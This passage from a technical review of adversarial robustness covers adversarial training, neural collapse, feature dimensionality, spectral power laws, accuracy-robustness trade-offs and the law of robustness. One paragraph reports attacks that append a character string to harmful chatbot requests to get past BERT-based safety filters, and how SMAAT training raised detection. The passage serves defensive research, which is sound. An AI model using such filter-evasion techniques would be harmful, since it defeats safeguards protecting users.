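where α is the step size and Π moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For CIFAR-10, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, took ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 out of 255 and the loss rises when the value rises. The first step moves it to 102, and if the sign of the gradient stays the same, the fourth step moves it to 108. A fifth step would give 110, so the projection returns it to 108. All 3,072 values move at once, and every step needs a new gradient. Ten attack steps therefore make training about eleven times as expensive.

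A popular variant called TRADES trains on both the clean and the attacked image. Its loss penalizes wrong answers on the clean image and, usually with a weight of 6, any difference between the network's predicted probabilities on the two images.

### Twelve components or 143

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, compared a ResNet-18 trained normally to one trained with TRADES at 8/255. The last layer before the output has 512 units in both networks. Explaining 95% of the variance in this layer took 12 principal components in the standard network and 143 in the robust one. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network use more dimensions to learn features.

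Neural collapse is a known explanation for the low figure. When training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) also describes how the class means spread as far apart as possible and the weights of the output layer line up with them. Su and colleagues credit Papyan, Han and Donoho with discovering the phenomenon in 2020.

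With ten classes, the angle between any two class means, measured from their common centre, approaches 96.4 degrees (cosine −1/9). The ten means add up to zero once the centre is subtracted, so they span only nine dimensions. The variance is the same in all nine directions, so eight of them carry 89% of it and reaching 95% takes all nine. One would expect a count of 12 from a network that has nearly collapsed.

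Collapse did not protect the ResNet-18 and VGG networks that Su and colleagues trained for 400 epochs. Some researchers had expected it to help because it puts the widest possible gaps between classes in feature space. Random noise of about the same size as the attack hardly disturbed the collapsed features, but the attack moved an image's features from its own class mean to the neighbourhood of another. The wide gaps did not help because a tiny change in the pixels can move the features all the way across them.

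### Collapse with and without robustness

Robust networks can collapse too. When Su and colleagues continued adversarial training until the networks classified every attacked training image correctly, the class means formed the same regular arrangement as in standard networks. Clean and attacked images had the same class means, but the attacked images stayed more spread out around those means.

Networks trained with TRADES fitted the training data equally well, but by most measures they were about ten times as far from full collapse. Ramesh and colleagues used TRADES for their robust network, so their figure of 143 may reflect that choice more than robustness in general. With ordinary adversarial training and enough epochs, the count on the training images might have been much closer to nine.

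The result also depends on whether the networks are compared on training or test images. Su and colleagues found that standard networks do not collapse on test images, and that adversarially trained networks are even further from collapse. A comparison on test images is therefore more likely to show higher dimensions in the robust network, even if both networks collapsed on the training images.

*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2020) compares four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using test images. Its own method trains a second network to tell the features of clean images from those of attacked ones, and trains the classifier to make the two sets of features indistinguishable. The table shows how many components carry 99% of the variance in each network's learned features, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks.

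| Training | Components for 99% of variance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 75 | 36.1% |
| TRADES | 70 | 43.5% |
| Feature desensitization | 12 | 34.5% or 37.3%, depending on the version |

Adversarial training hardly changed the dimension here. Feature desensitization cut it by more than 80% (the main text gives 9 components instead of 12), but the resulting network was less robust than the TRADES network, which had 70 components. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the number of components rose from 376 to 440 with adversarial training and fell to 339 with TRADES.

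These results conflict with those of Ramesh and colleagues. One TRADES network needs 143 components to explain 95% of the variance, while the other needs only 70 to explain 99%, even though in any single network 99% takes at least as many components as 95%. Both are ResNet-18 networks with nearly the same budget. They may differ in training length or in weight decay, which Stevinson and colleagues found can change the count severalfold in transformers. The increase from 12 to 143 therefore describes two particular networks and may not hold for others.

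Other ways of making networks robust can also give very different dimensions. *Parseval Networks* (2017) keeps the rows of every weight matrix nearly perpendicular and equal in length, so that a layer cannot stretch some directions much more than others. In two upper layers, capturing 99% of the features' variance took 81% and 56% of the available dimensions. It took only 0.4% in a comparison network whose training had also improved its robustness.

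*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that robust networks have a lower "effective dimensionality". In ResNet-18 networks, adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images, lowered it by 24%. This quantity appears to describe the network's parameters, not its features, so the finding could be compatible with Ramesh and colleagues' seemingly opposite result.

### Why clean features cannot show robustness

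We should not expect these counts to give a consistent answer. In the earlier example with data on the line x₂ = 0, the weight w₂ determines how fragile the classifier is but has no effect on clean inputs. Every statistic of the clean features, including the effective dimension and the degree of collapse, is therefore the same for a robust classifier and a fragile one.

A more direct approach is to measure how far an attack moves the features. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) did this for 48 small MNIST networks, 45 of them adversarially trained with one of three single-step attacks. They projected the features of clean and attacked images into a three-dimensional map and measured the distance between the two versions of each image, relative to the typical distance between clean images. They also counted how often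 an image's clean version was among the ten clean images nearest to its attacked version.

They report that defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and geometry. Networks trained against the attack they label l-infinity lost the least accuracy when tested on that attack. But at the larger attack budgets, their features moved farther than those of any other defended networks, averaged over all three attacks. At the largest budget, the clean version of an attacked image was among its ten nearest images only 30% of the time.

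Most of the disagreement comes from the tests. The attack labelled l-infinity changes only the most sensitive pixel by the full ε and the others by less, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel by ε. At the same ε, an undefended network lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy under the first attack and 23.2 under the second. Networks trained and tested on the first attack therefore faced an easier test. Under FGSM at the largest budget, the two rankings agree:

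| Training | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Relative movement of features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Attack labelled l-infinity | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

The experiment supports the idea that robust networks keep their features in place, but it cannot show how many dimensions the features occupy, because the map always has three.

### More features but smaller decision regions

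An increase in feature dimension, where it occurs, is consistent with Salvatore and colleagues' finding that robust networks have lower-dimensional decision regions. Feature dimension describes how features vary across real images, whereas the dimension of a decision region describes how much an input can vary, starting from noise, while the network remains confident of one class.

A classifier that uses more feature dimensions can have a decision region with fewer dimensions. Suppose images have 3,072 dimensions and a classifier calls an image a cat if a single measurement of it has the right value. Its features have one dimension, and its "cat" region has 3,071 because the measurement restricts only one direction. If another classifier requires 100 independent measurements to all have the right values, its features have 100 dimensions and its "cat" region has 2,972.

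This shows that the two findings are compatible, but real networks probably don't work this way. Even 143 such restrictions would leave 2,929 free directions, far more than the participation ratio of about 250 that Salvatore and colleagues measured. With ten classes, the predicted probabilities also depend only on the nine differences between class scores, so changes to the penultimate features affect the prediction along only nine directions. Most of the 143 dimensions may be variation within classes that training did not penalize. Any further restrictions on the decision region would have to come from earlier layers.

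### Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) uses the intrinsic dimension of different layers to explain why adversarial training affects image and language models differently. It lowers the clean accuracy of image networks, by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10. In BERT and RoBERTa, language models that convert a text into features for a classifier, adversarial training leaves clean accuracy unchanged or raises it slightly. It also improves their robustness less, by about 10 points on a news classification task compared with 40 on CIFAR-10.

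The explanation starts from the idea that training with off-manifold perturbations improves robustness, while training with on-manifold ones improves accuracy on new data. The claim about accuracy fits the view of Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors. When a layer's activations have a low intrinsic dimension relative to its width, most directions lead off the manifold, so a perturbation to those activations is likely to be off-manifold.

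Altinisik and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer with the two-nearest-neighbour method and divided it by the layer's width. From the first layer to the last, this ratio fell in BERT and RoBERTa but rose in three image networks and in three language models that generate text, including LLaMA-2. Adversarial training normally perturbs the input or the first layer, so they argue that its perturbations are mostly off-manifold for image networks and mostly on-manifold for BERT.

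Their method, SMAAT, instead perturbs the activations of the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension. In BERT and RoBERTa this is the last layer, so the attack does not need gradients through the whole network. SMAAT freezes the earlier layers and retrains only the classifier on top of them, which takes 25% to 33% of the computing time of standard adversarial training. The table shows the average accuracy under three attacks that replace words with similar ones. FreeLB++ perturbs the first layer.

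| | Standard | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| BERT, film reviews | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 30.5% | 55.8% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 3.8% | 18.1% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 15.7% | 39.9% | 82.6% |

SMAAT's clean accuracy stayed within half a point of standard training in all six cases. FreeLB++ had the highest clean accuracy in four of them, as the explanation predicts for first-layer perturbations.

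The researchers also tried SMAAT on filters that detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The attacker adds a string of characters to the request to get it past the filter. On one data set, this attack always fooled a standard BERT filter but never fooled one trained with SMAAT. On a larger data set, SMAAT raised the BERT filter's detection rate only from 26.4% to 51.6%, but it raised RoBERTa's from 0.3% to 96.8%.

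Two experiments test the explanation more directly. When Altinisik and colleagues applied adversarial training to different layers of BERT, robustness rose with the depth of the layer and clean accuracy hardly changed. When they applied it to the last layer of an image transformer and of LLaMA-2, where the relative intrinsic dimension is high, robust accuracy was about the same as with standard training. The second result is more informative because it shows that the last layer is not always the best place to perturb.

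Still, the lowest-dimensional layer was always at or near one end of the network, so the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of dimension from that of position. A model whose lowest-dimensional layer is in the middle would be a better test. The result for image networks also depends partly on dividing the intrinsic dimension by the layer width. In convolutional networks, the intrinsic dimension rises and then falls, but the ratio keeps rising because the layers get narrower.

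SMAAT retrains only the final classifier, so the large gains for BERT came without any change to its features. This fits the tilted-boundary account, because retraining could have removed harmful weights along unused directions. Alternatively, the retrained classifier may be so confident that replacing a word barely changes its confidence. Word-replacement attacks usually choose words by how much the model's confidence drops, so they can fail against such a classifier even if it is not robust.

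The explanation is weakest in accounting for the loss of clean accuracy in image networks. In the line example, off-manifold training shrinks w₂ without reducing clean accuracy. If the perturbations were off-manifold, one would expect no gain in clean accuracy, but the loss of 8 points needs another explanation.

### How fast the variance can fall

A count of components depends on a cut-off such as 95%. Another way to describe features is to sort the principal components by variance and measure how fast the variances fall. They often follow a power law, with the nth variance proportional to n^−α. A smaller α spreads the variance over more components, so the effective dimension is higher.

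Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, measured this exponent in the brains of awake mice. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex while the mice saw 2,800 natural images, and found that the nth variance was proportional to 1/n, an exponent of 1. They also proved that if the stimuli vary in d independent ways, the responses can be smooth only if the variances fall faster than a power law with exponent

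1 + 2/d.

A simple case shows where this limit comes from. Suppose the stimuli vary in one way, and the nth component of the response is a wave with n cycles and variance n^−α. More cycles make a wave steeper, so the nth wave's average squared slope is proportional to n² × n^−α. The sum of these terms over all n is finite only if α is greater than 3, which is 1 + 2/1. If the stimuli vary in d ways, about k^d waves have up to k cycles, so the nth wave has about n^(1/d) cycles. The sum is then finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. If α is smaller, the code is fractal, and two almost identical stimuli can produce very different responses.

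The limit is 3 for one-dimensional stimuli, 2 for two dimensions, 1.25 for eight, and close to 1 for natural images. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* estimates the intrinsic dimension of the same mouse responses at about 150, which would give a limit of 1.01. According to the abstract of a talk at the ENS in Paris, stimuli of lower dimension also gave exponents at the limit. The mouse's visual system therefore seems to use as many dimensions as it can while keeping its responses smooth.

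It is less clear that smoothness makes such a code robust. In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) proved that a population of neurons can represent a stimulus just as precisely in the fractal regime. They argue that the exponent of 1 instead balances precision against the energy the neurons use. But their result concerns noise, and a code can tolerate noise much better than an adversarial perturbation.

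The limit also strictly applies only to an infinite number of neurons. In a network with 2,000 units, the sum of squared slopes is finite for any exponent, so there is no exact threshold. The responses can still change quickly with the input if the variance falls slowly.

### Spectra of robust networks

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys too, though from only 166 neurons, and finds that more robust artificial networks match this pattern better. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, found a different pattern. They trained networks one layer at a time, using a loss that kept the ratio of the average squared distance between images of different classes to that between images of the same class at a set value slightly above 1. This is far from neural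 collapse, where the ratio would be infinite.

On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the deeper layers of these networks resisted attacks better than a network with standard end-to-end training. The variances followed one power law for the leading components and another for the rest. In the standard network, the variances of the minor components fell more slowly, so those components held more of the total variance. Ren and colleagues attribute the standard network's fragility to this. The comparison is weak evidence that the spectrum matters, because the two training methods differ in many other ways and the main tests used only FGSM and random noise.

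Changing the spectrum directly is a better test. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on clean MNIST digits, adding a penalty that pushed the variances after the tenth towards 1/n. With the penalty, the network's features had a much higher effective dimension, and it resisted both single-step and 40-step attacks considerably better.

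The smoothness theory does not explain this gain. The unpenalised network had the lower effective dimension, so its variances were already falling faster than 1/n. By the theory, it should have been smooth enough already, and making its variances fall more slowly should not have made it smoother. The penalty must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing which features the network learned.

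In fully connected networks with three hidden layers, Nassar and colleagues found that the penalty improved robustness when applied to all three layers but had no effect when applied only to the last. Forcing the second layer to have equal variance in every direction made the network more fragile, even when the last hidden layer had a 1/n spectrum. The dimension of the last hidden layer alone is evidently a poor guide to robustness.

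In *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022) tried a range of exponents instead of only 1. The table shows the exponents that gave the best results.

| Network and data | Best for robustness | Best for clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer, MNIST | 2 to 3 or higher | about 3 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, MNIST | about 2 | about 2.4 |
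| Convolutional, MNIST | no clear peak | lower values |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | about 3 | below 1 |

In fully connected networks, larger exponents, which lower the effective dimension, made the features more robust. Nassar and colleagues found the opposite in a similar network on the same data. However, Nassar and colleagues set a target for each variance after the tenth, while Gerum and colleagues controlled only the overall slope. The studies also differed in the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty generally improved robustness in the fully connected networks, so part of the benefit may come from the penalty itself and not from the exponent.

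On CIFAR-10, the exponent that gave the best clean accuracy differed from the one that gave the best robustness. The attack budget was 0.01, about a third of the usual one, and the networks were small. Even so, the experiments rule out a single best exponent for all networks and tasks.

Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on large gradients of the loss with respect to the input. These networks withstood attacks better than those with a 1/n spectrum, and their spectra did not follow 1/n.

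## What does robustness cost in accuracy, data and model size?

Altinisik and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks by about 8 percentage points. Leftover weights and tilted boundaries do not explain this loss. It may occur because the most accurate classifier relies on information that an attacker can easily change. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a robust classifier must lose some accuracy for this reason.

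### One strong feature and thousands of weak ones

The example has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One input value, the strong feature, equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The input also contains d weak features, each equal to η times the class plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. With d = 3,072 and η = 2/√d, or about 0.036, a single weak feature predicts the class only slightly better than a coin toss. But averaging the weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d, which is half of η, so the sign of the average matches the class 97.7% of the time.

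An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 2η, or about 0.072, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of an input from the other class, and the accuracy of their average falls to 2.3%. The same budget hardly affects the strong feature, because its two possible values are 2 apart.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
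|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Most accurate combination of both | 99.2% | 9.8% |

Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by about four points here, and more training data would not prevent this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one with 99% clean accuracy can reach at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%.

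The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature points to +1 while their weak features follow the pattern of −1. Without an attack, 5% of class −1 inputs look like this because their strong feature is misleading. After an attack, 95% of class +1 inputs look like this because their strong feature is correct, which is 19 times the share. A classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so it can classify the attacked inputs correctly only by misclassifying the clean ones.

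The example relies on the choice of norm and on a high intrinsic dimension, because the weak features vary independently. The l-infinity shift needed to reverse all the weak features is 4/√d, which falls from 0.14 for 784 features to 0.01 for 150,528. In the l2 norm, the same shift has length 4 for any number of features, while a change of just over 1 reverses the sign of the strong feature. At an l2 budget of 0.5, the average of the weak features is still right 93.3% of the time, so there is much less reason to ignore it.

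### Patterns that people do not notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such weak but useful features in real images. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it still does under the worst perturbation within the budget.

Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the resulting training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested the network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

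| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with a random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with a fixed new class for each old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the new class. The result with fixed classes is more convincing. If every training image that looks like a dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify the test images of dogs. With random classes, a little visible information about the new label can leak into the images, but Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for only a small part of the accuracy.

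Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as the training image, then gave it the training image's label. A network trained normally on these altered images was fairly robust on the ordinary test set. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Changing the training images can therefore make a normally trained network more robust.

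These experiments show that non-robust features are one cause of fragility but not the only one. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. Non-robust features also do not always force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, even though another classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

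They also analysed two classes with normal distributions that differ only in their means. A standard classifier measures each step relative to how much the data vary in that direction, so an attacker gains most by moving along directions with little variance. For a fixed total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable to l2 attacks when the variance is the same in every direction, which is also when the participation ratio is highest. In this model, a low effective dimension therefore makes the standard classifier more vulnerable. Adversarial training treats the data as if they varied more in every direction, which reduces the weight on directions with little variance.

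### When accuracy and robustness are compatible

Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) argued that a shortage of data can produce a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when the best possible classifier achieves both. They constructed such a problem and showed that adversarial training on a limited sample lowered clean accuracy. Adding unlabelled data recovered most of the lost accuracy.

In some experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, because the perturbed images acted as additional examples. As the number of training images grew, standard networks became more accurate on clean images than adversarially trained ones. More data therefore seemed to increase the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training, at least up to the size of the usual training sets. Later experiments with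 millions of additional images suggest that more data reduces this loss.

The shape of the data can also remove the trade-off. Yang and colleagues showed that the trade-off need not exist when the classes are far enough apart. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, allow the classes to overlap but assume the data has a low intrinsic dimension. In their main model, each input starts as k random numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the class. A matrix W maps these to d values, and a nonlinear function may then be applied to produce the input.

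They proved that the most accurate classifier becomes as robust as it is accurate when

ε × d^(1/2 − 1/p) ÷ (smallest non-zero singular value of W)

approaches zero. The budget ε applies in the lp norm, with p = 2 for l2 and p = ∞ for l-infinity. The singular value measures how strongly W represents the least visible of the k directions.

Suppose W treats all k directions equally and each input value has a variance of 1 within a class. The singular value is then √(d/k). For the l2 norm, the expression becomes ε√(k/d), which shrinks as pixels are added, partly because the same total change is smaller relative to a larger image. For the l-infinity norm, d cancels and leaves ε√k, which depends on the intrinsic dimension k but not on the ratio of ambient to intrinsic dimension.

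A budget of 8/255 is about an eighth of the standard deviation of a CIFAR-10 pixel value. If the most accurate classifier has 97.7% clean accuracy and k is 30, its robust accuracy at that budget is at least 90.5%. With k = 3,072, the same calculation gives no useful lower bound. This fits the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where thousands of features vary independently. If the low estimates of the intrinsic dimension of photographs are right, the trade-off should be much milder in real images than in that example.

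The result applies to the best classifier, and others can remain fragile. Javanmard and Mehrabi proved that a classifier that reads only one input value gains nothing from the low dimension. For linear classifiers, the protection weakens as more of the weight vector points off the manifold, as in the earlier example of a tilted boundary. They also fitted a simple generative model to MNIST zeros and sixes and computed the most accurate classifier for the images it produced. The gap between clean and robust accuracy closed as they lowered the number of latent dimensions. This supports the theory only for generated images, whose dimension is low by construction.

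If a coordinate carries no information about the class, like x₂ in the line example, a classifier can defend against changes to it by ignoring it, without losing accuracy. Tanner and colleagues (2025) found in a model of linear classifiers that adversarial training can defend certain directions without a loss of accuracy, but that defending others reduces accuracy substantially. The overall loss of accuracy then depends on how much of the useful information lies in those other directions.

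### Robustness needs more examples

A robust classifier can require more data even if it gives up no accuracy. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that, for two classes with normal distributions, learning to withstand l-infinity attacks takes more examples than learning to be accurate, by a factor that grows roughly like √d. The data vary equally in all d directions, so d is both the ambient and the intrinsic dimension.

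An example with d = 3,072 input values shows where the factor comes from. Each value averages +1 or −1, depending on the class and the position, and has added noise with variance √d/4, or about 13.9. The noise's standard deviation is therefore nearly four times the size of the signal. Yet a linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights is over 99.9% accurate on new inputs, because it combines weak evidence from all 3,072 values.

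Under an l-infinity attack of size 0.5, the robust accuracy of this classifier is about 2%. The attack can shift the classifier's score in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, and most of that sum comes from noise in the single training example. Averaging 14 examples reduces the noise in each weight to the size of the signal, and robust accuracy rises above 99.9%. The number of examples needed for this is proportional to the noise variance, which grows like √d by construction. One example is still enough for clean accuracy at any d.

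The extra data required here is mild compared with Prach and Lampert's task, where the robust rule is arbitrary and the number of examples needed grows exponentially. Here the robust classifier has the same simple form as the accurate one and only needs more precise weights.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that robustness can also require a larger network. A network with n parameters can usually fit n training labels exactly, but fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the data.

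They scale the inputs to have a typical length of about 1 and the labels to lie between −1 and 1. If a network with p parameters fits n labelled examples more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A small l2 change can alter the output of a network with a large Lipschitz constant substantially. To keep the constant near 1, p has to be about nd. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with the ambient dimension of 3,072 this comes to about 150 million parameters. With an intrinsic dimension of 30, it is 1.5 million.

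The proof starts with a fixed function that has Lipschitz constant L, and labels of +1 or −1 chosen by coin tosses. To fit the labels, the function must be close to +1 on about half the examples and close to −1 on the rest. Inputs where it is near +1 must be at least about 2/L away from inputs where it is near −1. Concentration of measure implies that two sets so far apart cannot both be large, so one has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that this function fits all n examples is therefore around exp(−nd/L²).

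A network with p parameters of limited precision can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent, and each function is another chance to fit the data. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

A simple construction shows that the law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a function can have a separate smooth bump around each training example, with its height set by the label. Storing the position and height of every bump takes n(d + 1) parameters. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions saves parameters but brings the points closer together, so the bumps must be steeper. Keeping 307 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions reduces the parameter count from about 154 million to 15 million and raises the Lipschitz constant by a factor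 of about 3.2.

### What the law assumes

Without noise in the labels, a small model can be robust. In the earlier example of two classes that each fill a ball, with a wide gap between them, a linear classifier with 3,073 parameters separates the classes robustly, whatever the number of training examples. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the difficult part of a real task as noise, but this is an interpretation, not part of the theorem. The law also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks.

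The factor d comes from concentration of measure, so it should reflect how the data vary. Bubeck and Sellke proved that the intrinsic dimension can replace the ambient one if the data lie on a surface with enough positive, sphere-like curvature in every direction. Data on a sphere of radius r behave as if their dimension were d/r², so a 30-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1 counts as having 3,000 dimensions. The required number of parameters therefore depends on the size of the surface as well as its intrinsic dimension.

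Without assuming concentration, Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a lower bound of about √(n/p) for any data distribution within a bounded region. This bound has no factor of d, so a smooth fit may need only about as many parameters as examples. They also proved a bound proportional to n^(1/d) that applies to networks of any size. For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.4 in 30 dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072, so this bound hardly restricts a classifier.

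*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies data with weaker concentration, such as independent values with the heavier tails of a Laplace distribution. The original law still holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. For larger networks, the proved lower bound on the Lipschitz constant drops to about n√d/p, so keeping the constant near 1 would require only about n√d parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10 if d is the ambient dimension. Peter constructed data for which the weaker bound is accurate, but only for networks with hundreds of millions of times as many parameters as examples.

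The calculations for CIFAR-10 also leave out the constants. In Peter's version for strongly concentrated data, the Lipschitz bound includes a factor of at most 1/512. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the bound exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than 600 parameters. The existing theorem gives a rule for how network size should grow with n and d, but it does not show that a robust CIFAR-10 network needs 150 million parameters, or even 1.5 million. A proof with better constants might give a stronger bound.

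Bubeck and Sellke assumed that the weights are not extremely large, and showed that the law of robustness can fail for three-layer networks without this assumption. Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the assumption for two-layer networks with ReLU or similar neurons and normally distributed data, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Kumar, Luo and Sellke extended the law to networks with most of their weights deleted, according to Peter. They count the remaining weights plus the information about the data contained in the choice of which weights to keep.

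The law still applies, with nearly the same bound, when a smaller network is trained to copy the behaviour of a large one. Having that many parameters also doesn't always make a network robust. Peter describes a result by Bombari and colleagues in which networks with random, fixed features stay fragile at every size, while another simplified kind of network becomes robust at about nd parameters.

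### Scaling up adversarial training

In practice, larger networks and more data do make adversarial training work better. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this by training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

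With good synthetic images, extra computation is used most efficiently when the network and the data set grow at about the same rate. For a hundred times more computation, each should be about ten times larger. By this standard, the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too big for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

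The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching the estimated human level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the record network used. This forecast is very uncertain because it extends far beyond the measurements, but it suggests that training larger versions of the same networks is an impractical way to reach human performance.

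Part of the predicted limit comes from attacked images that no longer fit their original label. Leaving out the 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and their estimate for people from about 90% to 96%, so the network is still well behind people.

### The best robust networks

In April 2026, the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. The table compares it with some earlier networks at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255.

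| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Parameters | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | – | none |
| WideResNet-34-10, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | – | none |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 267 million | 50 million |
| WideResNet-82-8, 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 79 million | 300 million |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | over 316 million | 300 million |

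The second-ranked entry modifies the leading network and scores 75.28% on the standard set of attacks. An attack adapted to the modification reduces this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score.

Between 2018 and 2024, robust accuracy rose by nearly 30 points, while the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks shrank from 7.6 points to 1.1. Much of the earlier loss was therefore not inherent in the task. The networks also became larger, but the gap narrowed even for the same design. A robust WideResNet-28-10 from 2019 has 89.69% clean accuracy. A later one trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.44%, and its robust accuracy is also higher.

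Comparing robust models with a single ordinary network understates how much clean accuracy they still lose, because the best standard classifiers now have nearly perfect clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) therefore compares robust models with both standard models of the same design and the leading standard models.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported a large improvement in ImageNet robustness at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. They reduced the compute needed by training first on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on larger images with stronger attacks.

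| ImageNet network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Parameters | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, earlier record | 78.9% | 59.6% | 197 million | 1.28 million |
| ViT-g/14, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 1,013 million | about 1.3 billion |

More varied data improved accuracy even without more training. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 1.28 million ImageNet images with a collection of 13 million, and kept the total number of images processed in training (counting repeats) the same, clean accuracy rose by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4. Enlarging the network further barely improved robust accuracy with the smaller collection but raised it by about two points with the larger one.

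Clean and robust accuracy still traded off when only the strength of the attack in the final stage changed. A network reached 75.0% clean and 50.6% robust accuracy with one attack step, and 73.0% and 52.5% with three. More data and larger networks can improve both figures, but for a given network and data set, greater robustness can still come with lower clean accuracy.

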